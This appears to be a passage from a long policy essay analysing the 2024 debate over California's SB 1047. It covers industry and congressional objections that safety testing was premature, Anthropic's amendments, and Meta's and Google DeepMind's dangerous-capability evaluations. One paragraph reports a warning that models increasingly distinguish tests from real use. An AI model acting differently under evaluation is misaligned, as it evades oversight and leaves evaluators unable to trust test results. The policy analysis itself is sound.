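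Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already found a problem with how the bill treated modified models. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model unless somebody had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to make a model "covered". But far less training can change a model's behavior. The staff compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behavior. They estimated that those examples would total roughly 200,000 tokens. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications, and proposed letting the state adjust the threshold starting in 2027.

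Test quality also matters more for open models. If a test turns out to have missed something, a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot get back weights it has published. Sherman treated the difficulty of foreseeing misuse as a reason not to hold open developers liable, but it is at least as good a reason for them to test thoroughly before release.

In the passages of his letter that the press quoted, Sherman did not make the substitution argument, which would have been that California could leave the matter alone because Meta already ran its own tests. He mentioned the joint work of industry and governments because it was unfinished. It would have been awkward for Meta to argue both that nobody knows how to measure a model's safety and that its own measurements were enough.

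### Google's letter, and what came later

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June. According to Korte and Gardiner, she said the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks and harms. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quoted Google as telling lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

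Friend's phrase about known risks may imply that she thought the harms the bill targeted were speculative. That would make the bill premature in one sense, but it differs from Sherman's claim about benchmarks. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) wrote that the top companies and their industry groups were saying it was "too soon to regulate", and that Google and Meta had taken unusually strong positions against the bill. He was describing the industry and did not quote Google as saying it was too soon.

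The two companies' formal positions were milder than their language. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Meta only as having "concerns".

By August Meta sounded less willing to negotiate. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, met the Los Angeles Times editorial board about a week before the amendments of 15 August. He said Meta was "aligned with the way (Wiener) describes the bill and the goals that he has" but was still worried about innovation, particularly in open source. He also called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", meaning he doubted edits could rescue it. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the Los Angeles Times article that reported the meeting,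 added that Meta declined to discuss the new amendments. McKinley's reported remarks do not mention benchmarks, so they do not show whether Meta thought the August changes had dealt with Sherman's complaint about standards.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much blunter. Lovely quoted him asking in June whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" and warning that AI startups would "just die" without open-source models. His prediction was about the bill's economic effects and had no bearing on whether anyone could test a model.

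None of these reports mentions Meta or Google asking Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Lofgren, asked him to do so on 15 August. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quoted their claim that it is "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy.

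### The argument in full

Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI, and represented part of Silicon Valley. Lovely reported that she had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties are not evidence that she was speaking for Google or Meta, and her argument has to be judged on its merits.

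Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), makes the case in roughly these steps:

1. The science of AI safety is "still in its infancy", and the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out SB 1047 are "significantly underdeveloped".
2. The bill nevertheless requires companies to follow guidance from industry and NIST that does not yet exist.
3. In particular, no standardized evaluation lets a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, although a developer's liability would depend on that question.
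4. Requirements built on such weak science may fail to protect the public.
5. The legislature should therefore put the bill aside for further study.

Sherman mainly complained that mandatory testing would be unfair to developers, who would have to meet standards that nobody had written. Lofgren added that the public might benefit little, because a company could run every test it had and still miss a dangerous capability.

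She also argued that the dangers were unproven. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address. Her first argument weakens this one, because if no existing evaluation can show whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the lack of evidence from evaluations is weak reassurance. She could still have pointed out that no such attack had happened, but the models then in use were all smaller than the ones the bill would cover.

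Her case on open source relied on a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on communications policy. The report recommended that the government not restrict openly available model weights for the time being, and that it actively monitor them for emerging risks. This is evidence against a ban on open release. But to monitor risks, the government would need to know what the newest models can do, and SB 1047's test records would have been one source of that information.

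### Wiener's answer

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) disputed Lofgren's claim that the standards "do not yet exist". NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the risk that people would misuse powerful general-purpose models, and the largest developers had made commitments in Seoul. A developer could learn something about what responsible testing involved from these documents.

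Lofgren was closer to the truth on the narrower point. A draft of best practices is not a standardized evaluation, and the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and decide how to measure against them. Neither gave developers a test that would establish whether a model could cause a critical harm.

Wiener did better when he defended the bill's design. He said its requirements suited an early-stage technology because they were neither a rigid list of rules nor a licensing scheme, which Sam Altman had recommended to the Senate in 2023. The bill referred to NIST standards and industry best practices, so its requirements could change as the field learned more. He also warned that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never legislate. "Never" is too strong, but Lofgren had not said how much agreement among scientists would be enough, or who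 would decide that they had reached it.

He cited press reports about biological weapons as evidence that the risks were real. One expert who had tested a model intensively said that such tools had improved within a year from "absolute crap" to "quite good". The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. These are specialists' judgments, not published measurements, so they do not refute Lofgren's claim about scientific evidence. But they show that people with relevant expertise had tried the models and thought they had learned something. The Nation (2024) said at the end of August that every company likely to train a covered model, including Google and Meta, believed or said it believed that its most powerful models might pose such risks in the near future.

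Wiener then cited the companies' own promises. He wrote that the heart of SB 1047 was to require the largest laboratories to perform the safety evaluations that they had "repeatedly committed to perform", so that the public would not have to rely on unenforceable commitments. This argument works only in part against Lofgren, because she had made no such promise and could consistently hold that the White House and Seoul commitments were premature too. It is much stronger against Meta, because five weeks before Sherman wrote his letter, the company had promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds and to hold back any model that it could not keep below them. A company can keep that promise only if it can tell how close a model is to the threshold.

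Lofgren did not change her mind after the August amendments. On 19 August, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the Assembly speaker, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and repeating that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were underdeveloped (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They added that researchers disagreed even about scope and definitions, and that the way to prevent weapons attacks was to control the physical tools attackers need.

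But they also praised the bill's new public reporting requirements, which they thought would "enhance transparency into frontier AI systems and their true risks". Much of what developers would have had to report was how they had tested their models. If those reports could reveal a model's true risks, the tests must already have been at least somewhat informative.

### Did the bill fix a benchmark?

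Even the June text of SB 1047, which Sherman was criticizing, let developers choose their own tests and revise their protocols if researchers came up with better ones. To that extent, "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" misdescribes the bill.

On one reading, though, Sherman was right. The June text required tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. If Meta believed that no existing test was sufficient, it could have chosen the best one available, but it would then have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it complied with a requirement it doubted anyone could meet. A company in that position has a fair complaint, even if it is free to choose its own test.

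How serious the complaint was depends on how much assurance counts as reasonable. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agreed that it is hard to bring out everything a frontier model can do and that industry practice was still developing, but noted that the bill's definition of reasonable assurance did not require certainty. Opponents who said that developers would have to prove every possible use safe were criticizing a requirement that was not in the bill.

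The August amendments then removed most of the remaining problem, because developers could choose specific tests later and only had to take reasonable care, which is possible even with imperfect tests. Anthropic also thought the science of testing was at an early stage, but it had asked for changes to the bill instead of its withdrawal.

The amendments did less to address Sherman's complaint about open source. Platformer reported that people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would be exempt. That would have protected small companies that modify Llama, but Meta would still have had to consider what those companies might do with it.

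### The tests Meta and Google had already run

On 23 July, four weeks after Sherman's letter, Meta released its largest model yet, Llama 3.1 405B. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of SB 1047's threshold. In the accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described two studies of uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. The studies covered two of the bill's critical harms.

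For the weapons study, Meta recruited people with little or moderate relevant expertise and put them in teams of two. Each team had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had only the internet, and others had Llama 3 as well. Specialists scored the plans, and Meta found no significant improvement from using the model. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

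In the cyberattack study, 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half novices, attempted two simulated hacking challenges of similar difficulty. They could use the internet for the first challenge, and both the internet and Llama 3 405B for the second. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

Google DeepMind had published its own tests in March. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) describes new evaluations of the Gemini 1.0 models, covering persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could spread copies of itself and acquire resources), and the ability to reason about itself. In the persuasion tests, the model chatted with human participants and tried, for example, to get them to click on a suspicious link. In the cybersecurity tests, it had to break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden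 text, and it solved some of the easier challenges but not the hardest. It failed most of the self-proliferation tasks, although it completed some of the individual steps. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but noted early warning signs. The tests did not cover biological or chemical weapons.

Sherman's sentence about benchmarks can still be true despite this evidence, if we read it strictly. Meta's studies were custom experiments with no agreed passing score, and another company could not easily have repeated them and compared results. Google DeepMind's researchers presented their work as a pilot that they hoped would help build a rigorous science of such evaluations. That supports Sherman's and Lofgren's premise that the science was young.

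It gives weaker support to their conclusion that mandatory testing was premature. The bill never required a shared benchmark, and Meta could have written its two studies into a safety and security protocol. The studies might not have been "sufficient" under the bill's June text. With 31 people in each group, the hacking study could have missed a modest effect. Everyone in it used the model on the second challenge, so a difference in difficulty between the challenges could have hidden or exaggerated the model's help. The other study had people plan an attack on paper, which differs from making a pathogen in a laboratory. But Meta thought its evidence good enough to support publishing the weights of a model that it could never recall.

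The main problem with this argument, when it comes from a company that releases models, is that a test is equally accurate whether the company runs it voluntarily or because the law requires it. If the tests of 2024 were too weak for California to judge whether a model was safe, they were also too weak for Meta to do so. Lovely made a similar point, writing that the companies seemed to apply their wait-and-see approach only to regulation while they raced to build more powerful systems.

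Meta could have replied that a company can use a weak test as one input to its own judgment and change the test next month, whereas a law attaches penalties to the result, and a court might later decide with hindsight that the company should have done better. That worry is reasonable, and it would justify narrower penalties or clearer protection for developers who test in good faith. But it hardly supports the view that the state should not require tests at all.

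The bill exempted models the size of those available in 2024, which weakens the argument that lawmakers could wait because those models were harmless. Platformer's columnist was sympathetic to calling the bill premature because "today's models have shown no risk of creating catastrophic harm", and he thought President Biden's executive order would offer some protection if later models proved more capable. President Trump revoked the order five months later.

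### Testing standards since 2024

The gap that Sherman and Lofgren identified has narrowed but not closed. NIST issued a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice, published that July, agree to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks, but the code doesn't set a single benchmark for every company. This is close to the approach Wiener had defended.

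In 2025, while Senator Wiener was promoting SB 53, his office said that several California developers had designed "industry-leading safety practices including safety evaluations", and that frontier companies' own reporting showed worrying jumps in capability across several kinds of threat. This is a sponsor's description of the field, but it uses the companies' test results as evidence, and Lofgren had thought nobody could yet do that with confidence.

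Some of the science of testing has become harder since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. Researchers in 2024 worried mostly about whether their tests were good enough, and they now also have to ask whether a model behaves the same way outside tests.

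## Why did Anthropic draw a different conclusion from the same practices?

Anthropic agreed with Meta and Congresswoman Lofgren that the science of testing was young. It had its own testing policy, but it asked California to rewrite SB 1047 rather than citing that policy as a reason not to legislate. In July 2024, it argued that its experience showed a compulsory safety and security protocol (SSP) would not be too burdensome, but that the state knew too little to decide what the protocol should contain. In August, after Senator Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

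### Two lessons from one policy

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the first letter on 23 July and sent it to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He wrote that the company did not support the bill as it stood and gave its position as "support if amended" (Anthropic, 2024). That version of the bill still had the reasonable assurance standard, the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division.

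Dempsey first explained why there should be a law at all. Anthropic did not believe that "the private sector has adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively", so it thought companies needed "regulatory incentives" to invest in safety and security. He made no exception for Anthropic. A company that holds this view cannot also make the substitution argument, because that argument depends on companies having enough reason to test well without a law.

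He then called the bill's SSPs "broadly similar in spirit" to the frontier safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, had already adopted. Anthropic had applied its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches and found the policy effective and "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

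This feasibility argument is stronger coming from Anthropic than from Senator Wiener or the Assembly's staff, because Anthropic would have had to bear the duty. But its experience covered only part of what the bill required. Anthropic had written its own policy, could revise it at will (as it has since done), and answered to no court for how well it complied. It had also placed all its models of the time at level 2 of its own scale, below the point at which the policy required much stronger safeguards or a pause. The two launches were good evidence that a large developer can write a plan and run the tests, but weak evidence about the cost of holding back a finished model or defending a choice of tests against the Attorney General.

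Dempsey drew his second lesson from Anthropic's trouble with the same policy. The company's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, and the first launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". The policy was less than a year old. He concluded that the field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement", and that the state might well be wrong about which precautions work. Policies like these were "wet clay", he wrote, and overly specific rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

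Dempsey started from much the same premise as Rob Sherman of Meta, but he did not object to a mandate as such. He thought it was too early to prescribe the content of safety tests, but that the state could still require companies to test and to have a plan, without specifying what a good plan looked like. He expected best practices to emerge once companies had to publish their plans and compare them.

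The July bill seems less prescriptive than Dempsey suggested, since it let developers choose their tests and only required them to "consider" state guidance. But in the June text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, the Frontier Model Division would both write that guidance and accredit the auditors. Auditors who needed the Division's accreditation would probably have treated its guidance as more than a suggestion. Dempsey's worry was reasonable, although it was more about what the Division might do later than about what the bill already specified.

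### Anthropic's alternative

Dempsey wanted to replace most pre-harm enforcement with what he called deterrence. The proposal had three steps:

1. A company that spends more than $100 million training a model must write and publish an SSP, but the state neither prescribes nor enforces its contents.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state can act only to make sure that the company publishes its SSP and does not misrepresent how it follows it.
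3. If a catastrophe occurs, and the SSP fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

Dempsey called the third step the core of the proposal and defended it by comparing AI with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer, however, can at least in principle train its model to refuse to help. Dempsey argued that developers therefore have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models catastrophically and to take reasonable measures against it. Each company's published SSP would record what it considered reasonable care, and a court could later hold the company to that standard.

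His detailed list of amendments went slightly further than the summary. It would also have let the state act before harm occurred if a company failed to implement its own SSP or if a model posed an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

### One incident under the bill and under the proposal

Suppose a developer spends $200 million, not counting labor, on a covered model. The only test for biological weapons in its SSP is a set of multiple-choice questions, and the model scores poorly on them. The developer knows that its competitors have biologists try to plan an attack with their models' help, which is a much harder test to pass, but it decides not to pay for one and releases the model. Six months later, an employee tells the Attorney General that the test was too weak. A year after that, a group uses the model to help make a pathogen and kills several hundred people.

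Under the bill as the committee described it in June, the Attorney General could have acted on the employee's report. The SSP had to name tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance", and the state could argue that a multiple-choice test was not sufficient. The civil penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, or $20 million in this case. Dempsey confirmed in July that the state could still seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred. The officer who had certified compliance under penalty of perjury would also have had reason to worry about a perjury charge.

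But under the June text, the Attorney General could not have had the model withdrawn so easily. The state could obtain an injunction or shutdown order only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and it is doubtful that a weak test alone would have counted. After the attack, the state could have sought either order, as well as deletion of the model and damages for the people injured.

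Under Anthropic's proposal, the employee's report would probably not have led to state action. The developer had published an SSP, followed it and described it truthfully, so the state would have had no case unless it could show an imminent catastrophic risk. The state could have acted at once if the developer had skipped a promised test with biologists or published a false score.

After the attack, a court would have asked whether the developer's SSP fell short of best practices, and the competitors' use of biologists would have been strong evidence that it did. If the court also found that the shortfall contributed to the deaths, the developer would have been liable alongside the attackers.

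The two schemes therefore differ most in how they treat a company that tests badly and is honest about it. Anthropic was betting that such a company would foresee a lawsuit and pay for a better test. That works only if the company thinks an attack is possible, has enough money for a judgment to matter, and expects that victims could prove a better test would have made a difference.

Dempsey weakened his own case on the first of these conditions. He thought the proposal should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against risks they did not believe in. But most of the harm would fall on other people, and a company that thinks the chance of an attack is nearly zero is unlikely to change its tests for fear of being sued over one. A fine for inadequate testing would have given it a reason to change them regardless of what it believed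 about the risk.

### Which requests did the August amendments meet?

Dempsey committed Anthropic to supporting the bill only if the Legislature made every change on his list. The table compares his requests with the bill's final text.

| Anthropic's request in July | The final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to a missing or ignored SSP, false statements about it, and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines for breaches of the testing duties require harm or imminent risk; injunctions are available for any violation | Partly |
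| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | It is relevant whenever a court judges reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division, but the Government Operations Agency writes guidance and binding rules for audits | Partly |
| Let that agency raise the threshold for covered models | The agency can move the computing thresholds up or down | Partly |
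| Remove the rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | No such rule | Yes |
| Remove the duty on cloud providers to check large customers | The duty remains | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to SSP matters and direct employees | Protection still extends to contractors and to dangerous models outside the bill's scope | Mostly not |
| Expect less precise and reproducible tests, especially before training | Developers record specific tests before release, in enough detail for others to replicate | Partly |
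| Make sure outsiders can test a model before the developer has finished testing it | The duties before release do not apply to use solely for training or reasonable evaluation | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | No perjury penalty | Yes |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude authorized military and intelligence work | The catch-all remains, with no such exclusion | No |
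| Have developers publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the state | Developers publish it, but also send it to the Attorney General, who can ask for the full version | Partly |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | No mention of either as a remedy | Partly |
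| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | No |

Anthropic's influence on the amendments is well documented. In the Reuters report *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, Nidumolu wrote that Wiener had revised the bill "relying in part on input from Anthropic". *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) went further, crediting the amendments entirely to the company in its headline. Wiener had also named Anthropic when he announced the amendments.

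Dempsey had objected that a developer cannot list every later test in advance because a training run can last months. Calvin, speaking for a sponsor, gave nearly the same reason for the change that let developers specify their tests after training.

Other changes had more than one source. According to the June committee analysis, Wiener had already promised further amendments to the enforcement and whistleblower provisions a month before Dempsey wrote. CalChamber's coalition had complained about criminal liability. Calvin attributed the end of uniform pricing to startups as well as larger companies. The June text also partly included the idea of judging a developer by the quality of its SSP. It required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that considered how rigorous the SSP was and how it compared with those of similar developers. The final bill put these considerations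 into the statute. Anthropic's letter probably helped determine which amendments Wiener made, but he might have made several of them without it.

### Amodei's letter to the governor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day OpenAI sent Wiener its letter of opposition. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which fits the table above. Amodei thought the bill was now good enough that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this". He set out the pros and cons and did not ask the governor to sign.

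He repeated the feasibility argument more cautiously, writing that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", given the importance of averting catastrophic misuse. As evidence of the danger, he cited Anthropic's work with biodefense and cybersecurity specialists, which pointed to the potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

The first benefit he listed is the closest thing in either letter to a direct reply to the substitution argument. He wrote that several leading developers had frameworks like the SSP, naming Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but that "some companies have still not adopted these policies" and others had been vague about theirs. He did not name the companies without one, which included Meta. He also wrote that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their SSPs or "the results of the tests they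 have conducted". Later in the letter, he added that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether a company followed its plan or what its tests had found.

This objection to relying on voluntary testing is strong because it holds even if every company does test. A legislator who hears that a model passed its tests cannot tell whether the company was careful, careless or lying. Amodei was also in a position to know how much a developer could leave out.

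But he overstated the bill's remedy. The final text banned false or materially misleading statements about an SSP only if they also broke another state law, so this clause banned little that was not already illegal. That wording also suggests that "nothing prevents" was too strong a description of existing law. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that false statements to the authorities would now bring civil penalties, but the bill's main penalty clause applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The bill would have made false statements easier to catch, because developers would have had to keep their test results and give an auditor access to their unredacted records.

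The second benefit Amodei saw was the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its SSP, which was Dempsey's third step. Amodei thought this link would encourage developers to write protocols that worked.

The third benefit Amodei saw was that the bill would advance the science of reducing risk. He accepted that the field's youth was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but thought it was also a reason to push companies to invest in that science and not only in more powerful models. Lofgren wanted better standards before a law, but Amodei thought some of the research depended on a law, because companies would do more of it if the quality of their tests affected their liability.

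He expected the objection to prescriptive rules to hold only until best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". After that, detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might suit AI too. Lofgren had given no such timeframe, and neither had Sherman in the passages of his letter that the press quoted.

Amodei also answered OpenAI's main argument, without naming the company. He conceded that catastrophic risks touched on national security and "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but he feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". He suggested that California could use federal expertise, since US AISI would probably publish guidance based on its work with Anthropic and other companies. US AISI announced a formal agreement with Anthropic eight days later.

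### His objections to audits and injunctions

Amodei's main remaining worry about the audits was that they might bring back the prescriptive enforcement that Anthropic had wanted to remove. The Government Operations Agency would issue nonbinding guidance on SSPs and binding regulations for auditors. Auditors would have to assess compliance with all the duties, including the vague duty to take "reasonable care". An auditor unsure what reasonable care meant might simply check whether the developer had followed the agency's guidance.

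The bill's text only partly supports this worry. The binding regulations were to cover the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the auditing process, not the content of a developer's tests. A developer could also have rejected an auditor's recommendations, as Amodei noted, but it would still have had to publish a report that said it had fallen short. Amodei thought the arrangement would probably not cause unnecessary enforcement before harm, but he objected to its ambiguity. He did not object to audits themselves, and elsewhere in the letter he named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

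He was also concerned that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm had occurred. He called this "substantially narrower than previous pre-harm enforcement" but "still a vector for overreach". Pre-harm enforcement had become narrower for fines but broader for injunctions, at least compared with the June text, which allowed injunctions only after harm or under an imminent threat. The final text dropped this condition, although California's ordinary law on injunctions would still have required a threat of irreparable injury.

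Amodei said the Legislature had also not met Anthropic's requests on the cloud-customer checks, the 72-hour reporting deadline and the whistleblower provisions. He expected all these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

### Did Anthropic make the bill workable or weaken it?

On a sympathetic reading, Anthropic turned a seriously flawed bill into a workable one that developers could follow. Much in the text supports this. Under the amendments, developers no longer had to name every test before training, or certify under penalty of perjury that tests from a young science were sufficient. The amendments also kept the central duties, including writing an SSP and withholding a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But if "workable" means acceptable to the rest of the industry, the amendments failed, since OpenAI came out against the bill after Wiener had made them.

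The less sympathetic reading is that Anthropic removed the enforcement from a testing law. Tech Policy Press summarized the August change as "narrowing pre-harm enforcement by cutting the attorney general's ability to seek civil penalties". In the hypothetical case, when the employee reports the weak test, the Attorney General can no longer seek the $20 million fine without showing that the model already poses an imminent threat.

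Even after the amendments, the Attorney General could have acted before harm occurred. According to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, a court could order a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to sell access to the model. In the hypothetical case, the state could have asked a court to halt distribution until the developer ran a better test.

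They did make it a weaker deterrent. An injunction mostly orders a company to run the test it skipped, whereas a fine punishes the company for skipping it. A developer that expected nothing worse than such an order, legal costs and bad publicity could have skipped an expensive test and waited to see whether anybody noticed. The annual audits would have made a skipped test more likely to be noticed.

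How much Anthropic contributed to the weaker enforcement depends on the provision. Dempsey had wanted the state to be able to act before harm against a company that ignored its own SSP or lied about it. The final bill allowed fines for this only if there was harm or imminent risk, so on this point the Legislature softened the bill more than Anthropic had asked. But Anthropic had asked for weaker enforcement of test quality than the final bill provided. The final bill let a court decide before any harm whether a developer's testing was good enough. If the Legislature had adopted the July list in full, the state could not have acted against a company that published a poor test and described it honestly until people were hurt or a catastrophe was imminent.

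## What did the trade associations say on the companies' behalf?

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the main industry coalition against SB 1047. By August 2024, it was arguing against the bill by citing the White House voluntary commitments as a sign that its members wanted national rules. In its letters of March, May and September, and in an August notice to legislators, it did not claim that its members already tested their models well enough to make a state law unnecessary. At the committee hearings of 2 April and 18 June, only supporters of the bill brought up the companies' existing testing.

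### The spring letters

Ronak Daylami, a CalChamber policy advocate, signed the coalition's letters. On 26 March, she wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of eight associations, including TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). She mentioned voluntary commitments once in the letter, which CCIA (2024) published, writing that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments" and that it went beyond federal guidance and the laws of any other country. Her reason was that it covered models customers had fine-tuned.

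If the bill demanded more than the companies had promised, their promises did not already cover everything in it, which weakens the argument that the promises could substitute for the bill. The comparison is more useful against the argument that the companies could feasibly comply, because a company that can keep its own promises might not be able to meet much heavier requirements.

Daylami was right about the commitments, since nobody who signed them had agreed to certify a model's safety to a state under penalty of perjury. Her claim about other countries' laws was less well supported. At the June hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she believed companies would have to go significantly further to comply with the EU AI Act. Daylami replied that she had been told the bill went further than the Act in some respects, but that she could not vouch for this and had not had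 time to compare the two since the bill was amended.

In her March letter, she relied far more on what the federal government was doing. She pointed out that President Biden's executive order required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results, and that NIST was already working on testing guidelines. She thought it made more sense to let US AISI finish its work, after which "safety and security protocols tied to those safety standards could be considered". She was combining the federal-venue argument with the prematurity argument, and she left room for a compulsory SSP later. An association convinced that voluntary testing was enough would have had no reason to do that.

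On 8 May Daylami wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on behalf of ten associations. She reused most of the March text in the letter, which SIIA (2024) published, but now asked the state to wait for NIST instead of US AISI. In a new sentence, she wrote that best practices for red-teaming and testing covered models were "actively being determined" by bodies such as NIST and ISO, the international standards organization. She concluded that these bodies' standards should take precedence over any that California's planned Frontier Model Division might write.

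That is a better argument against a state office inventing its own tests than against a duty to test. A developer could have followed NIST's drafts and updated its protocol when they changed. Daylami also suggested that developers keep their documentation internally, which she thought would be more secure than having California hold sensitive files. Companies would still have had to document their work, but the state would have had little to check unless it could also ask to see the documents.

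### The White House commitments in August and September

In August the coalition began citing the commitments to support its case. In a *Floor Alert* urging legislators to vote no, CalChamber wrote that California should support a national approach to avoid increasingly fragmented rules, and that this was why "many of our members have signed on to the White House voluntary commitments". The alert acknowledges the end of the perjury penalty, so it must date from after Senator Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August.

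CalChamber claimed that its members preferred national rules to state ones, but a legislator reading quickly could have taken its statement to mean that the industry had the problem under control. CalChamber did not say which members had signed, what tests they had run or what the tests had found. Only fifteen companies had signed by the end of September 2023, so "many" cannot have been a large number.

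CalChamber's explanation of why the companies signed is also doubtful. The first seven signed in July 2023, and Wiener did not publish even an outline of his bill until that September. The companies may have been worried about state laws in general, but they intended the commitments to lapse once regulation took effect.

CalChamber then insisted that "the federal government IS acting", citing as an example the draft guidance US AISI had issued in July to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. This claim is about federal action, so it could have been true even if no company had tested anything. It is also weaker than it sounds, because developers were free to ignore the guidance.

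On 6 September, Daylami asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Her letter, CalChamber (2024), had fourteen signatories, but they did not include SIIA or the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, which had both signed in March and May. She wrote that many members had "actively supported" the White House commitments, Biden's executive order and Newsom's own order on AI. A company could say it supported the commitments without having signed them, even if it had no AI models.

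She then said the coalition would support "something similar in California by way of an Executive Order or bill next year", and suggested that it could start from US AISI's new guidance. The offer committed the coalition to very little, because it is not clear what "something similar" meant. She had just listed two executive orders and a set of promises, so she could have meant another set of promises, an instruction to state agencies, or a duty to report test results like the one in Biden's order.

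Still, the coalition's apparent openness to a California bill in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the argument that the companies' own testing made a state law unnecessary. It also undercuts Daylami's claim, earlier in the same paragraph, that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions". If the coalition could accept a state bill the following year, it objected more to this bill and its timing than to state legislation in general.

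She argued that the state could afford to wait because SB 1047 regulated a technology that "does not yet exist" to prevent threats that did not appear imminent. She also asked Newsom not to rush because of the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections", since California could act the next year whoever won. This was a reasonable answer to people who feared that a new president would undo Biden's order. President Trump did undo it, and California did act the next year, but in between, the federal duty to report test results, which Daylami had cited in the spring, no longer applied to developers.

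### Associations that wrote separately

Todd O'Boyle, of the tech industry association Chamber of Progress, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, two weeks before Daylami (Chamber of Progress, 2024). He did not mention voluntary commitments, existing tests or federal action. Like CalChamber, he objected to having to certify a model before training it, and he called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". He wrote that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok and other scenarios with "no basis in reality".

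He was just as critical at the end of August, when Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* quoted him as saying that California was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". By then the Legislature had long since removed the pre-training certification he had criticized in March.

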